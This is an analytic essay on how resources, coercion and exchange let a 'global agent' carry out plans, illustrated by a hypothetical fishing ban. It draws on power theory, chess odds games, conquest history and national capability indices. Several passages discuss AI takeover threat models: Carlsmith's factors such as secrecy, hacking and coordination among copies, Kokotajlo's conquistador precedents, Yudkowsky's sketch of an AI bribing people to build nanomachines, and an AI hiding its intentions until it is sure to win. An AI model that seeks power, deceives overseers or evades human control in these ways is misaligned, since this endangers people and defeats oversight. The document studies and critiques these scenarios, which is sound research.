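# Power beyond intelligence: how military, economic and coercive capacities let a global agent carry out its plans

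## What power means once intelligence is set apart

People use the word "power" for at least two things. One is the means an actor holds, such as armies, money, land and loyal officials. The other is the actor's ability to get results, especially results that depend on what other people do. Everyday speech treats the two as the same, often harmlessly, but an actor with great means can still fail to get results, as when a large army loses to a small one or a rich buyer meets an owner who won't sell.

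The difference between intelligence and power matters most for plans that concern the whole world. A global agent is an actor that has such plans and can act on that scale. A state, an alliance or a company may be one, and an AI system could in principle become one. Such an agent has to reason well about the world to choose a good plan, but carrying it out also takes ships, budgets and a great many people who had no part in making the plan.

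Suppose a global agent wants every country to stop fishing at sea for twenty years so that fish stocks can recover. Choosing this plan takes knowledge of fish, economics and the governments likely to object. The agent could have all of that knowledge and still have no means of keeping trawlers in port.

### Why intelligence needs a narrow definition

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of mental abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. In a footnote, he rejects broader definitions that would also cover "solving problems" or "achieving objectives".

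Defining intelligence more widely, as success in reaching goals, causes several problems. Suppose two agents reason equally well about the fishing ban, and one of them is given two hundred patrol ships. That agent will now be better at enforcing the ban, so by the wider definition the ships have made it more intelligent, even though its reasoning hasn't changed. The wider definition also makes it impossible to test the claim that the more intelligent agent tends to prevail, because whoever prevailed would count as more intelligent for that very reason. Finally, it makes intelligence mean nearly the same thing as power, which Max Weber's classic definition, as given in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, describes as the chance of realizing one's own will even when others resist.

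The narrow definition does not perfectly separate power from intelligence. Carlsmith lists research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion as tasks that give significant power in today's world to whoever performs them at an advanced level, and all of these are largely mental work. A workable rule is to count the skill as intelligence and whatever it works on or through as a power resource. For example, knowing which argument would move a fisheries minister is part of intelligence, while an appointment with the minister and a reputation that makes the minister listen are power resources.

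Human dominance over other species, which people often attribute to intelligence, also depends on tools, institutions and other people. Carlsmith points out that one person with no schooling and no help from others would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many places. His example suggests why it is useful to consider power separately from intelligence.

### Resources held, or a relation between agents

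Scholars of world politics traditionally treated power as something states hold. According to *Power Analysis Encyclopedia Entries* (2010), classical realists, who saw world politics as a contest among states with no government above them, took an actor's resources as an indicator of its strength, and therefore of its capacity to control events. The inference from strength to control is the weak point in this view.

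In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as a relation in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. Every driver complies, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who diverts the same drivers from their usual route does have power over them.

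Dahl then takes the relation apart. The base of A's power consists of the resources A can exploit, and he describes it as "inert, passive" until A does something with it. The means is what A does, for example making a threat or a promise. The scope is the set of responses A can draw from B. The amount is a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not act. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor does not change that chance, so the request gives the professor no power. A threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in 100, so the professor's power over whether the student reads the book is 0.98.

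The same calculation applies to the fishing ban, using made-up figures. If a fleet has a 10 percent chance of staying in port without a threat and a 70 percent chance when the agent threatens to confiscate its boats, the agent's power over that fleet is the difference, 0.6. If the fleet has gone bankrupt and would stay in port anyway, the agent's power over it is zero, no matter how many ships are on patrol.

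Dahl did not think such numbers add up to a general score. He could get ten students to take an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town, and the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He saw no non-arbitrary way to say whether he or the police had more power. Describing a global agent as "powerful" is likewise largely incomplete without specifying whom it has power over and what it can get them to do.

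The bankrupt fleet shows where Dahl's definition of power differs from that of the political theorist Keith Dowding. In *Power and Luck* (2012), Dowding treats power as a disposition that stays the same when other people's preferences change, while the actor's luck varies. On his view, an agent that could have kept the fleet in port still has its power and was merely lucky not to need it. His version seems better for judging a twenty-year plan, since the fleet may find new investors in year three. Dahl's version is easier to test, because it compares what happens with and without the agent's action.

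Dowding also distinguishes "outcome power", the ability to bring about or help bring about outcomes, from "social power", the ability to deliberately change another actor's incentives. A global agent needs both. Dahl's definition covers only relations among people, so it excludes launching a satellite to watch the fishing grounds, even though the ban may well depend on that satellite.

David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), used the relational view to explain why strong states so often fail against weak ones. He preferred to say that the strong state "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", whereas the usual explanation is that it had good cards and played them poorly. Planes loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack but be useless for rescuing a captured ship at short notice, and a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters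 with them would be sure to lose.

Baldwin objects that the bad-play explanation lets analysts blame any failed forecast on clumsy or timid leadership without asking whether the resources suited the task. If A threatens to beat B and B is a masochist, the threat will fail however skillfully A delivers it. Agents do make mistakes, though, and conversion, the process of turning resources into results, involves losses. Baldwin's answer is that an estimate of a state's capabilities should already include the probability that conversion succeeds.

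The philosopher Peter Morriss uses the term "vehicle fallacy" for equating power with the things that confer it. A patrol ship confers the power to stop trawlers, but not if it has no fuel or the trawlers are an ocean away. Dowding replies that there is no fallacy if one measures resources relationally. The power of money, for instance, depends on how money is distributed. A fund that could pay every idle crew loses much of its power once a rival offers those crews twice as much to keep fishing. The reply seems right, but it gives up most of what made the resource view attractive, because one can no longer judge an agent's power from a list of its possessions without also knowing what every other party holds.

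### Resources that serve many purposes

Writers on AI risk tend to approach power in terms of the agent's own planning. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever is useful to many different agents with many different aims "in a given environment". He suggests that one can also think of it as the number of options an agent has.

He gives two lists. The first follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and names aims that would help with almost any other aim: staying in existence, keeping one's objectives unchanged, improving one's cognition, developing technology and acquiring resources. The second covers factors that could decide whether an AI system's bid for power succeeds:

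- capability enhancement, secrecy and hacking
- computing resources, money and automated infrastructure
- human labour and social influence
- technology development, coordination among copies of the system, and destructive capacity

He offers the second list as an illustration and calls the whole discussion speculative. He intends the discussion partly to show how many constraints could keep an agent that seeks power on a large scale from getting it.

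Once intelligence is set apart, power clearly includes money, infrastructure, labour, influence over people and the capacity to destroy. Better cognition and hacking skill count as intelligence. Computing hardware is harder to classify, because an AI system both possesses it and thinks with it.

Baldwin's argument casts some doubt on this account, because Carlsmith's definition covers resources that work across many purposes and Baldwin held that political resources mostly do not. He granted that money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises are useful in more situations than most things are, but he thought no political resource was nearly as convertible as money is in a market. He put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed otherwise. Carlsmith presents the wide usefulness of such resources as an empirical matter.

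Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. The hiders, who were rewarded only for staying unseen, learned to seize and lock blocks. Later they learned to lock away ramps, which were of no obvious use to them but would have let the seekers over their walls. The experiment shows agents learning to control resources without being directly rewarded for it. It also fits Baldwin's account, since the ramps were worth controlling only because of the game's rules. The phrase "in a given environment" is therefore an important part of Carlsmith's definition.

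In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) sort power by the channel it works through, and apply the same five kinds to citizens, states, companies and AI systems. These are economic, epistemic (control over data and over what passes for fact), narrative (influence over how people interpret the facts), authoritative (obedience that rests on accepted legitimacy) and physical power. Most of Carlsmith's items fit this scheme. Its main addition is legitimacy, which he does not list separately. Legitimacy could help a great deal with the fishing ban, since a captain who accepts the agent's right to close the sea needs less payment and less monitoring. The scheme has no obvious place for secrecy or for coordination among copies.

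### Force, threats and exchange

Much of the standard vocabulary for using power against other agents goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Brute force means taking or destroying something directly, without needing the other side's consent, as when the agent's sailors board a trawler and tow it to harbour. Coercion means threatening harm so that the other side, here the trawler's captain, chooses to comply because complying looks better than the harm.

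Threats come in two kinds, deterrence and compellence. Deterrence aims to prevent an action, as when the agent warns a fleet in port not to leave. Compellence aims to bring an action about, as when the agent orders a fleet already at sea to turn round. The kind depends on what the other side is doing at the time, so a single patrol may deter one boat from leaving port and compel another to turn back.

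In an exchange, the agent offers a benefit for what it wants, such as a yearly payment to a fishing village for not fishing. Whether an act counts as exchange or coercion depends on what the other side already counts on. The first payment is an offer, but by the tenth year the village has budgeted for the money, and a hint that it might stop works as a threat. Persuasion differs from all of these because it changes what the other side believes or wants without changing the rewards or penalties.

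An agent with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, might succeed by brute force alone, but any other agent has to combine methods.

### What the fishing ban would take

| What the agent must do | Capacities that serve it | How it works on others |
|---|---|---|
| Detect violations | Satellites, aircraft, port inspectors, analysts | Mostly without their consent |
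| Pay those who lose income | Money, and a way of getting it to crews | Exchange |
| Persuade governments and publics | Access, credibility, scientific standing | Persuasion |
| Threaten those who still want to fish | Means of punishment, a reputation for using them | Deterrence and compellence |
| Seize vessels | Armed ships, boarding crews, harbours | Brute force |
| Sustain the effort for twenty years | Steady revenue, replacement ships, successors who keep to the plan | All of the above, repeated |

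The methods in these rows depend on one another. Threats work only if illegal fishing can be detected, because a captain who expects the same treatment whether or not he fishes has no reason to stop. Seizing vessels requires persuasion, because impounded boats have to be kept in some country's harbour and that country has to agree. Payment may turn out to be the most expensive method, though it looks like the gentlest. If demand for fish holds up while the legal catch falls to nothing, the price of an illegal catch rises, and so does the sum needed to pay a crew to stay at home.

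The difficulty of sustaining the ban for many years is easy to underrate. If there is a 97 percent chance that the money, ships and political support all hold through any given year, and each year is independent of the others, the ban has about a 54 percent chance of lasting the full twenty years. To raise that to 90 percent, the agent would need about a 99.5 percent chance of all three holding each year.

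## How resources and intelligence combine in carrying out a plan

An agent that wants its fishing ban to last twenty years can improve its chances by planning better or by committing more ships and money to the plan. Up to a point, either can make up for a lack of the other. People who write about very intelligent agents disagree a great deal about where that point is.

### Resources and the set of feasible plans

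*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent acting in a universe made up of separate regions. At each time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The paper uses "resources" broadly to include, for example, a technology the agent needs before it can take some action.

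A strategy in this model is a full sequence of actions and allocations. It is feasible if the agent can cover every step with what it holds at the time. The agent chooses a feasible strategy that leads to the final state it values most. If F(R) stands for the strategies that are feasible with resources R, and P for some extra resources, then:

F(R) ⊆ F(R + P)

An agent that gains resources can still carry out every strategy it could before, because it can leave the extra resources unused. Its best strategy is therefore at least as good as before, which is why Benson-Tilsen and Soares call resources "never detrimental". The extra resources help only if they make a better strategy feasible.

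The agent in this model knows every strategy and always finds the best one, so its planning cannot improve. A small example with made-up numbers can bring planning in. Suppose the agent has 20 units of resources and knows three plans for protecting fish:

| Plan | Cost at first | Cost after better planning | Physical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the main fishing grounds by satellite and publish the names of offending boats | 10 | 10 | 8 |
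| Inspect catches at the ports | 25 | 15 | 12 |
| Patrol the oceans | 60 | 60 | 45 |

At first the agent has enough resources only for the satellite watch. Then it works out that most of the catch comes ashore at a few dozen harbours, so it needs inspectors only there. Port inspections now require 15 units, which the agent has. Five more units of resources would also have made the inspections feasible.

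How much this insight helps depends on the resources the agent already has. With 12 units, it still could not carry out the inspections. With 30, it could have carried them out without the insight, but now it has enough left over to run the satellite watch as well.

The agent can't afford ocean patrols however well it plans, because ships, fuel and crews cost at least 45 units. It might still think of another plan that achieves much the same thing, such as persuading insurers to drop any boat that fishes illegally. A physical minimum like this applies to a particular plan, and there may be cheaper ways to reach the same goal that nobody has thought of.

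The agent can also use one plan to pay for another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions that ties up some resources but doesn't permanently use any up. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy that the panels later return. If our agent could sell its satellite images to shipping companies for 40 units more than they cost, it would have the 60 units it needs for patrols.

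Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent will sometimes take resources from a region it does not care about. If those resources allow a better strategy than any available without them, every optimal strategy involves taking them. The result still holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

They illustrate this with a toy world made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose it cares about a region of four 0s and doesn't care about another region of four bits. Using only its own region, it can burn two bits and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the other region, it can flip all four of its bits and score 4.

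In the model, the agent trades and cooperates as long as that brings in more resources than taking them by force or other means. It would therefore treat the same partner differently as it grew stronger.

### Does more power always help?

Resources in the model are harmless partly because the agent can store them for free and ignore them, but real ships need crews and repairs. If upkeep is 5 percent of a resource's value each year, a fleet worth 60 units needs another 60 units of upkeep over the twenty years of the ban.

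Other agents also react to what an agent holds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can handle several agents only by assuming the agent already has some general way of predicting how its actions will turn out. A neighbouring state might see fifty new patrol ships as preparation for war and start building warships, which could leave the agent worse off than before it bought the patrol ships. Schelling pointed out that having fewer options can even help in bargaining. If the agent gives up its right to grant exemptions from the ban, fishing companies have less reason to spend years lobbying for an exemption.

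Alexander Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as roughly the value an agent can expect to achieve from there, averaged over the goals it might have. They prove that positions with more options have at least as much power for "most" goals, where they count "most" over the different ways of shuffling the rewards among the possible states.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses an example in which an agent can shut itself down permanently or enter one of two rooms, each of which offers several further states. If the agent values shutdown at 3 and every state in the rooms at 2 or less, it does best to shut down, even though the rooms give it more options. This is consistent with the earlier result about extra resources. An agent loses nothing by gaining options if it keeps the ones it already had, but entering a room means giving up the shutdown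 state, which this agent values most.

Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how one counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, and the agent can never leave this network once it enters. By the same theorem, entering the network now tends to be the better choice, although the agent has in effect still shut itself down. This result is a problem for Carlsmith's suggestion that one can think of power as the number of options an agent has.

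His main objection concerns motives. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents reach many goals, that agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He disputes only the last two claims, which are about what agents will do, so his argument does little to challenge the usefulness of resources for a given plan.

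Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but concludes that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. In the case of the fishing ban, a navy and a large bank account are hard to compare without knowing whether the agent plans to seize boats or pay their owners. Thorstad cites a related argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. For example, a global agent that destroyed every fisheries ministry would have to run the ports itself.

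Extra resources do not hurt an agent that gives up nothing to get them, loses nothing by ignoring them and provokes nobody by having them. Otherwise, one has to compare how much they help the plan with how much they hinder it.

### When someone opposes the plan

In the feasible-plan example, the cost of each plan was fixed. If fishing companies fight the ban, what the agent needs depends on what they put into the fight. Economists often model such a struggle with a contest function, a form that goes back to Gordon Tullock:

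p = (q₁R₁)^m / [(q₁R₁)^m + (q₂R₂)^m]

Here p is the chance that side 1 wins, R is a side's resources and q is its effectiveness per unit of resources. The exponent m sets how strongly an advantage in qR affects the result. The chances are nearly even when m is close to zero, but the side with the higher qR almost always wins when m is large.

Suppose the agent has one-tenth of its opponents' resources but uses them twice as effectively. Its strength is 2 against 10, so at m = 1 it wins 2/12 of the time, or about 17 percent. At m = 2 it wins 4/104 of the time, or about 4 percent. The table gives the chances for other levels of effectiveness, still with one-tenth of the resources:

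| Effectiveness relative to the opponents | Chance of winning at m = 1 | Chance of winning at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9% | 1% |
| 2 times | 17% | 4% |
| 5 times | 33% | 20% |
| 10 times | 50% | 50% |
| 20 times | 67% | 80% |

In this formula, doubling effectiveness has the same effect as doubling resources. A higher m hurts the side with fewer resources until its effectiveness makes up for the whole shortage, and helps it beyond that point. Other models weigh resources and effectiveness differently. For example, one version of Lanchester's equations for battle losses gives numbers more weight than quality.

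An agent's chance of success also depends on how many contests it can enter and how many it must win. At m = 1, an agent with a 17 percent chance in each contest has about a 0.5 percent chance of winning three out of three. If it can try ten times and needs to win only once, its chance is about 84 percent. A smuggler often needs only one success in many attempts, while whoever enforces a global ban is closer to having to win every time. The 84 percent figure holds only if the agent survives each defeat with its resources intact, which is unlikely after a failed attempt to seize power.

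Nobody has measured q or m for global plans. The formula is useful mainly because it requires anyone who claims that a clever agent would beat a much stronger opponent to specify how much more effective the agent would have to be.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess is one of the few settings where people have measured how much skill can make up for missing resources. In a game "at odds", the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Players also have Elo ratings, which use the same mathematical form as the contest function. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the expected odds by ten.

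In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports playing handicap games against Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of 3549. He put his own rating at about 1100, which gave him nominal odds of about one in a million in a normal game. When Stockfish played without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. Without a rook, it beat him about 20 times in a row before he drew a game, and he needed roughly 30 more games to win one.

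At queen odds, he tried to avoid large mistakes and traded pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5 and a bishop or knight 3, he started with 39 points against 30. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, 27 points remain against 18, so his advantage grows from 30 to 50 percent. Trading also left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

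He concludes that some shortages of resources are too large for any level of intelligence to overcome. That seems right in general, but the experiment is weaker evidence of where the limit lies. Playing without a queen is hopeless against a perfect opponent, and Stockfish chooses moves that would hold up against a nearly perfect one, with no particular skill at confusing an amateur.

Developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since built versions for odds games against people. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes these bots, describes a public challenge in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish 30 games with more wins than losses. In the first 300 or so games, with three minutes a side, Leela scored over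 86 percent against strong players. Kaufman then added an extra second per move. Several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test, held in November 2025. The human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card.

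| Leela at rook odds | Average human rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, against top-50 grandmasters | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| Long games in Jerusalem | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

In long games, the estimated break-even point against Leela is a human rating of about 2400, roughly master strength, when Leela plays without a rook, and about 2600 when it plays without a knight. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with less than 97 percent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

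The gap of nearly 600 points between the two rows shows how much the humans gained from time to think, which helped them as an extra piece would have. The amateur played Stockfish without the time pressure of blitz, so his results are not directly comparable with Leela's blitz results.

Even so, much of the difference between Stockfish and Leela probably comes from their different kinds of skill. According to a post in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Leela plays the trickiest move available and avoids trades, which counters the method that beat Stockfish. The post describes the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura as visibly frustrated by this when he played Leela.

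More computation alone did not produce skill at odds chess. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that earlier odds versions of the engine played better as they searched more positions, but only up to a point. After that, they began to play like ordinary engines and got weaker at odds chess. The paper's improved search method gained about 150 rating points against people online.

Piece odds also show that resources are worth more to a skilled player. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of international master level, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. The contest function does not capture this, because it multiplies effectiveness and resources as separate numbers.

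The online results may make Leela look somewhat stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing or choose harder odds once they start winning, and that they copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. The Jerusalem games avoid most of these problems, but only 31 of them were at rook odds, and many of the players were young and probably better than their ratings.

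Chess also leaves out most of what a global agent would face. Both sides see the whole board and take turns, so neither can hide a move or make ten moves while the other makes one. Players can gain a new piece only by getting a pawn to the far end of the board, and they can't recruit the opponent's pieces or invent new kinds. titotal notes that secrets, new technology and betrayal would tend to favour the more intelligent side, but also that the shortage of resources could be far greater than being short a queen, for instance if an AI system faced all the world's armed forces while still depending on people for electricity.

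The odds bots also had more practice than an agent trying to enforce a global ban would get. They had played more than a million games by December 2025, and their developers could adjust them after watching them lose. The agent would get perhaps one attempt, and its opponents would also learn from it.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small forces have defeated much larger ones in real wars. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three such cases to argue that an agent would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire, and Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire, which he entered in 1532 with 168 soldiers. In the same period, Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

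Kokotajlo concludes that a small advantage in technology, cunning and experience can be enough for a force to take over a region thousands of times its size. He chose three cases close together in time and place because that makes luck or individual genius a less likely explanation.

The figures he gives for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, show how much depended on local allies. Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops, 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, 16 cannons and 13 boats. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats.

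Allies explain most of what seems miraculous about the Spanish victory over the Aztecs. If the Spanish had fought alone, each of them would have faced between 80 and 300 Aztec warriors and, by the contest function, would have needed to be that many times as effective as each warrior for an even chance. With their allies included, the attackers had between a quarter and two and a half times the Aztecs' numbers, so they needed to be only 0.4 to 3.7 times as effective per person.

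Cortés won those allies partly through intelligence and partly because the region was already divided. He negotiated with them, and the Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of them too. But the city of Tlaxcala, his most important partner, was already considering rebellion against the Aztecs when he arrived, so he found a large army with much the same short-term goal as his own. Someone equally cunning would have had nobody to recruit in a united empire.

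The other main objection concerns disease. Europeans had considerable immunity to smallpox, while people in the Americas had none. Before Pizarro's invasion, an epidemic killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war over the throne. Critics add that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. African populations did not collapse from European diseases, and malaria killed many of the Europeans.

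Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. Afonso mostly took trading ports, which is less than conquering an empire, but Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than he had. Kokotajlo also argues that an epidemic that killed 90 percent of a population would reduce its strength about tenfold, so invaders facing odds of ten thousand to one would still face odds of a thousand to one. If disease kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there is weak evidence of how far technology and experience could have taken them.

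Kokotajlo and his critics disagree about how much an epidemic that kills 90 percent of a society weakens each survivor. Kokotajlo's estimate of a tenfold loss of strength assumes that the survivors fight about as well as before. His critics think that a society in which most people have died loses its chain of command, its harvests and its ability to act together. If each survivor is also only a hundredth as effective, strength falls a thousandfold in all. The critics seem closer to the truth about the Inca, whose epidemic removed the leadership and split the army, although a thousandfold drop would be hard to show.

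In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had since read more history and that his overall opinion had not changed.

His cases refute the idea that an attacker must start out stronger than everyone else combined, but they are weaker evidence that such attacks usually succeed, because he selected them for having worked. Pánfilo de Narváez, for example, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico.

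The Spanish and Portuguese conquests also provide little evidence about intelligence in the narrow sense, because there is no reason to think that the invaders reasoned better than the people they attacked. The invaders brought power resources (steel, horses, cannons and ocean-going ships), and they also had experience from earlier conquests.

### Can intelligence obtain the resources it lacks?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent would not stay short of resources for long. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he sketches an AI system that starts with little more than an internet connection. It emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that can build more advanced ones. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what such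 a system could do, since one more intelligent than he is should be able to find a better plan.

In terms of the feasible-plan model, almost every step of his scenario uses resources that belong to someone else, and each step supplies the resources for the next. He can accept that every plan has a physical minimum, but he denies that people can work out the minimum for a goal from the plans they know, much as an amateur who has only played Stockfish would misjudge what Leela can do without a queen.

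The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also separate intelligence from power, which they understand as the ability to change one's environment. In their view, much of the knowledge needed to act in the world comes from trying things in practice, and cost and safety limit how fast anyone can do that. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to expand their tests gradually because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Organisations also decide what an AI system may access, and they can shut out one they do not trust.

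A simple sum shows why the time needed for experiments matters so much. Let L be the time a project spends on thinking, W the time it spends waiting for results, and s how many times faster the agent thinks:

T = W + L/s

If a project takes two years of thinking and eight one-year trials in sequence, thinking ten times faster shortens it from 10 years to 8.2. Infinitely fast thinking would shorten it to 8.

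Yudkowsky's side can answer that W is not fixed. An agent that learns more from each result may need four trials instead of eight, so the project would take little more than four years. Or it may run the trials side by side and finish in little more than one year. Whether either is possible depends on the project. Fish need years to grow and breed, so even an agent that understands them perfectly has to wait.

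Some things are also hard to predict however intelligent the agent is. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Real weather forecasts are no better than historical averages after roughly ten days.

An agent that cannot predict what will happen can often prepare for whatever does. A patrol fleet that can sail in any weather does not need a forecast three weeks ahead. Sturdier ships cost more, so the agent is using resources to make up for what it cannot know, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's scenario.

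The two sides also disagree about whether anyone would notice in time. Sceptics such as titotal point out that if people discover a hostile AI system early, they can use their enormous advantage in resources against it. A common reply is that a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. That may be true, but a system that has to look harmless cannot openly buy weapons, recruit an army or take over a power station, so it has fewer feasible plans just when it has the fewest resources.

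Neither side has shown that it is right in general. Yudkowsky's argument relies on plans that by his own account people may be unable to find, which makes it hard to test. His protein scenario also depends on a long series of steps working with little or no trial and error, and nobody has shown that they would. Narayanan and Kapoor can cite many delays in the history of technology, but a delay that has slowed every human project could still be avoidable.

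The disagreement is easier to work through when one asks who has a particular missing resource and why they might hand it over. Intelligence can help a great deal when the owners are careless, want something the agent can offer or have a quarrel the agent can exploit, as Tlaxcala did. Most of the ways an AI system might gain money, computing hardware or human help depend on owners like these. In the case of the fishing ban, a persuasive agent with no ships might well get a friendly navy to lend it some, but it would have a much harder time persuading a navy whose government relies on income from fishing.

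## Measuring power and predicting who prevails

A global agent deciding whom to pay, whom to threaten and whom to leave alone needs to estimate how strong everyone else is. The contest function assumes that this estimate is already available as a figure R for each side's resources. Political scientists have tried since the 1960s to calculate that figure for states, and they have compared their results with the record of wars and disputes.

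### An index with six parts

The most widely used count is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It comes from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives yearly figures from 1816 to 2022 for each state's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The project turns each figure into a share of the world total for that year and takes the mean of the six shares:

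CINC = (sum of the six shares) / 6

Rounded public statistics for 2022 illustrate this for China and the United States. The project uses its own definitions, for instance of what counts as a city, so its official scores will differ somewhat from these.

| Share of world total, 2022 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 18% | 4% |
| Urban population | 20% | 6% |
| Iron and steel production | 54% | 4% |
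| Energy consumption | 26% | 16% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 7% |
| Military spending | 13% | 39% |
| Mean of the six (CINC) | 23.5% | 12.7% |

China's six shares add up to 141 percent, so their average is 23.5 percent, or 0.235 on the project's scale from 0 to 1.

Steel accounts for most of China's lead. If only the other five shares are averaged, China leads by 17.4 to 14.4 percent. Steel output was a sensible sign of military strength when states competed to build battleships, but much of China's steel in 2022 went into buildings.

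Because every part has the same weight, a mistake in one can distort the whole score. An early version of the data set listed Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15,200 thousand instead of 1,004 thousand. Correlates of War reports that fixing this typo lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. If the rest of the world had about 20 million soldiers, the typo raised Russia's share of military personnel from 5 to 43 percent. A sixth of that difference is a little over 0.06, which is close to the reported drop.

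The index also doesn't depend on what an agent wants to do. In 2007, Ethiopia scored about 0.004 and Norway 0.0016, which made Ethiopia more than twice as strong by this measure. But anyone planning a fishing ban would worry much more about Norway, which has one of the world's larger fishing industries and a coast guard that polices it. Ethiopia has no coast and had no navy at the time.

### Subtracting what a country needs for itself

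In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that CINC and gross domestic product (GDP) share a bias because both count a country's gross resources without deducting what it must spend to keep itself going. A country uses up inputs in production, has to feed and look after its people, and has to keep order at home and guard its borders. A poor country with a huge population may spend nearly everything on these, leaving little to use against anyone else. Beckley calls what remains after these costs a country's net resources.

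No country publishes accounts of its net resources, so Beckley uses a proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. If two countries have the same GDP but one has half the population, that country scores twice as high.

One of his main examples is the rivalry between Britain and China in the era of the Opium Wars. When the first war began in 1839, China had the world's largest economy and about 800,000 soldiers on paper. Britain never sent more than about 20,000 men. Most of the Chinese soldiers were scattered in small garrisons and did police work, so the government could not easily gather them, while British ships could choose where to attack. In 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, cutting the route that carried grain to Beijing. China accepted Britain's terms the following month.

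Estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison make it possible to see how much the proxy helps. He puts output per head in 1850 at $600 in China and $2,330 in Britain, in 1990 prices. For 1870 his figures are $530 and $3,190. The table gives Britain's score as a multiple of China's on three measures:

| Measure | 1850 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| GDP minus subsistence | 0.64 | 1.9 |
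| GDP × GDP per head | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The middle row is based on surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online book, describes it as GDP minus the least a country must spend to keep its people alive. The row assumes that this minimum is $400 a head, Maddison's own figure for subsistence.

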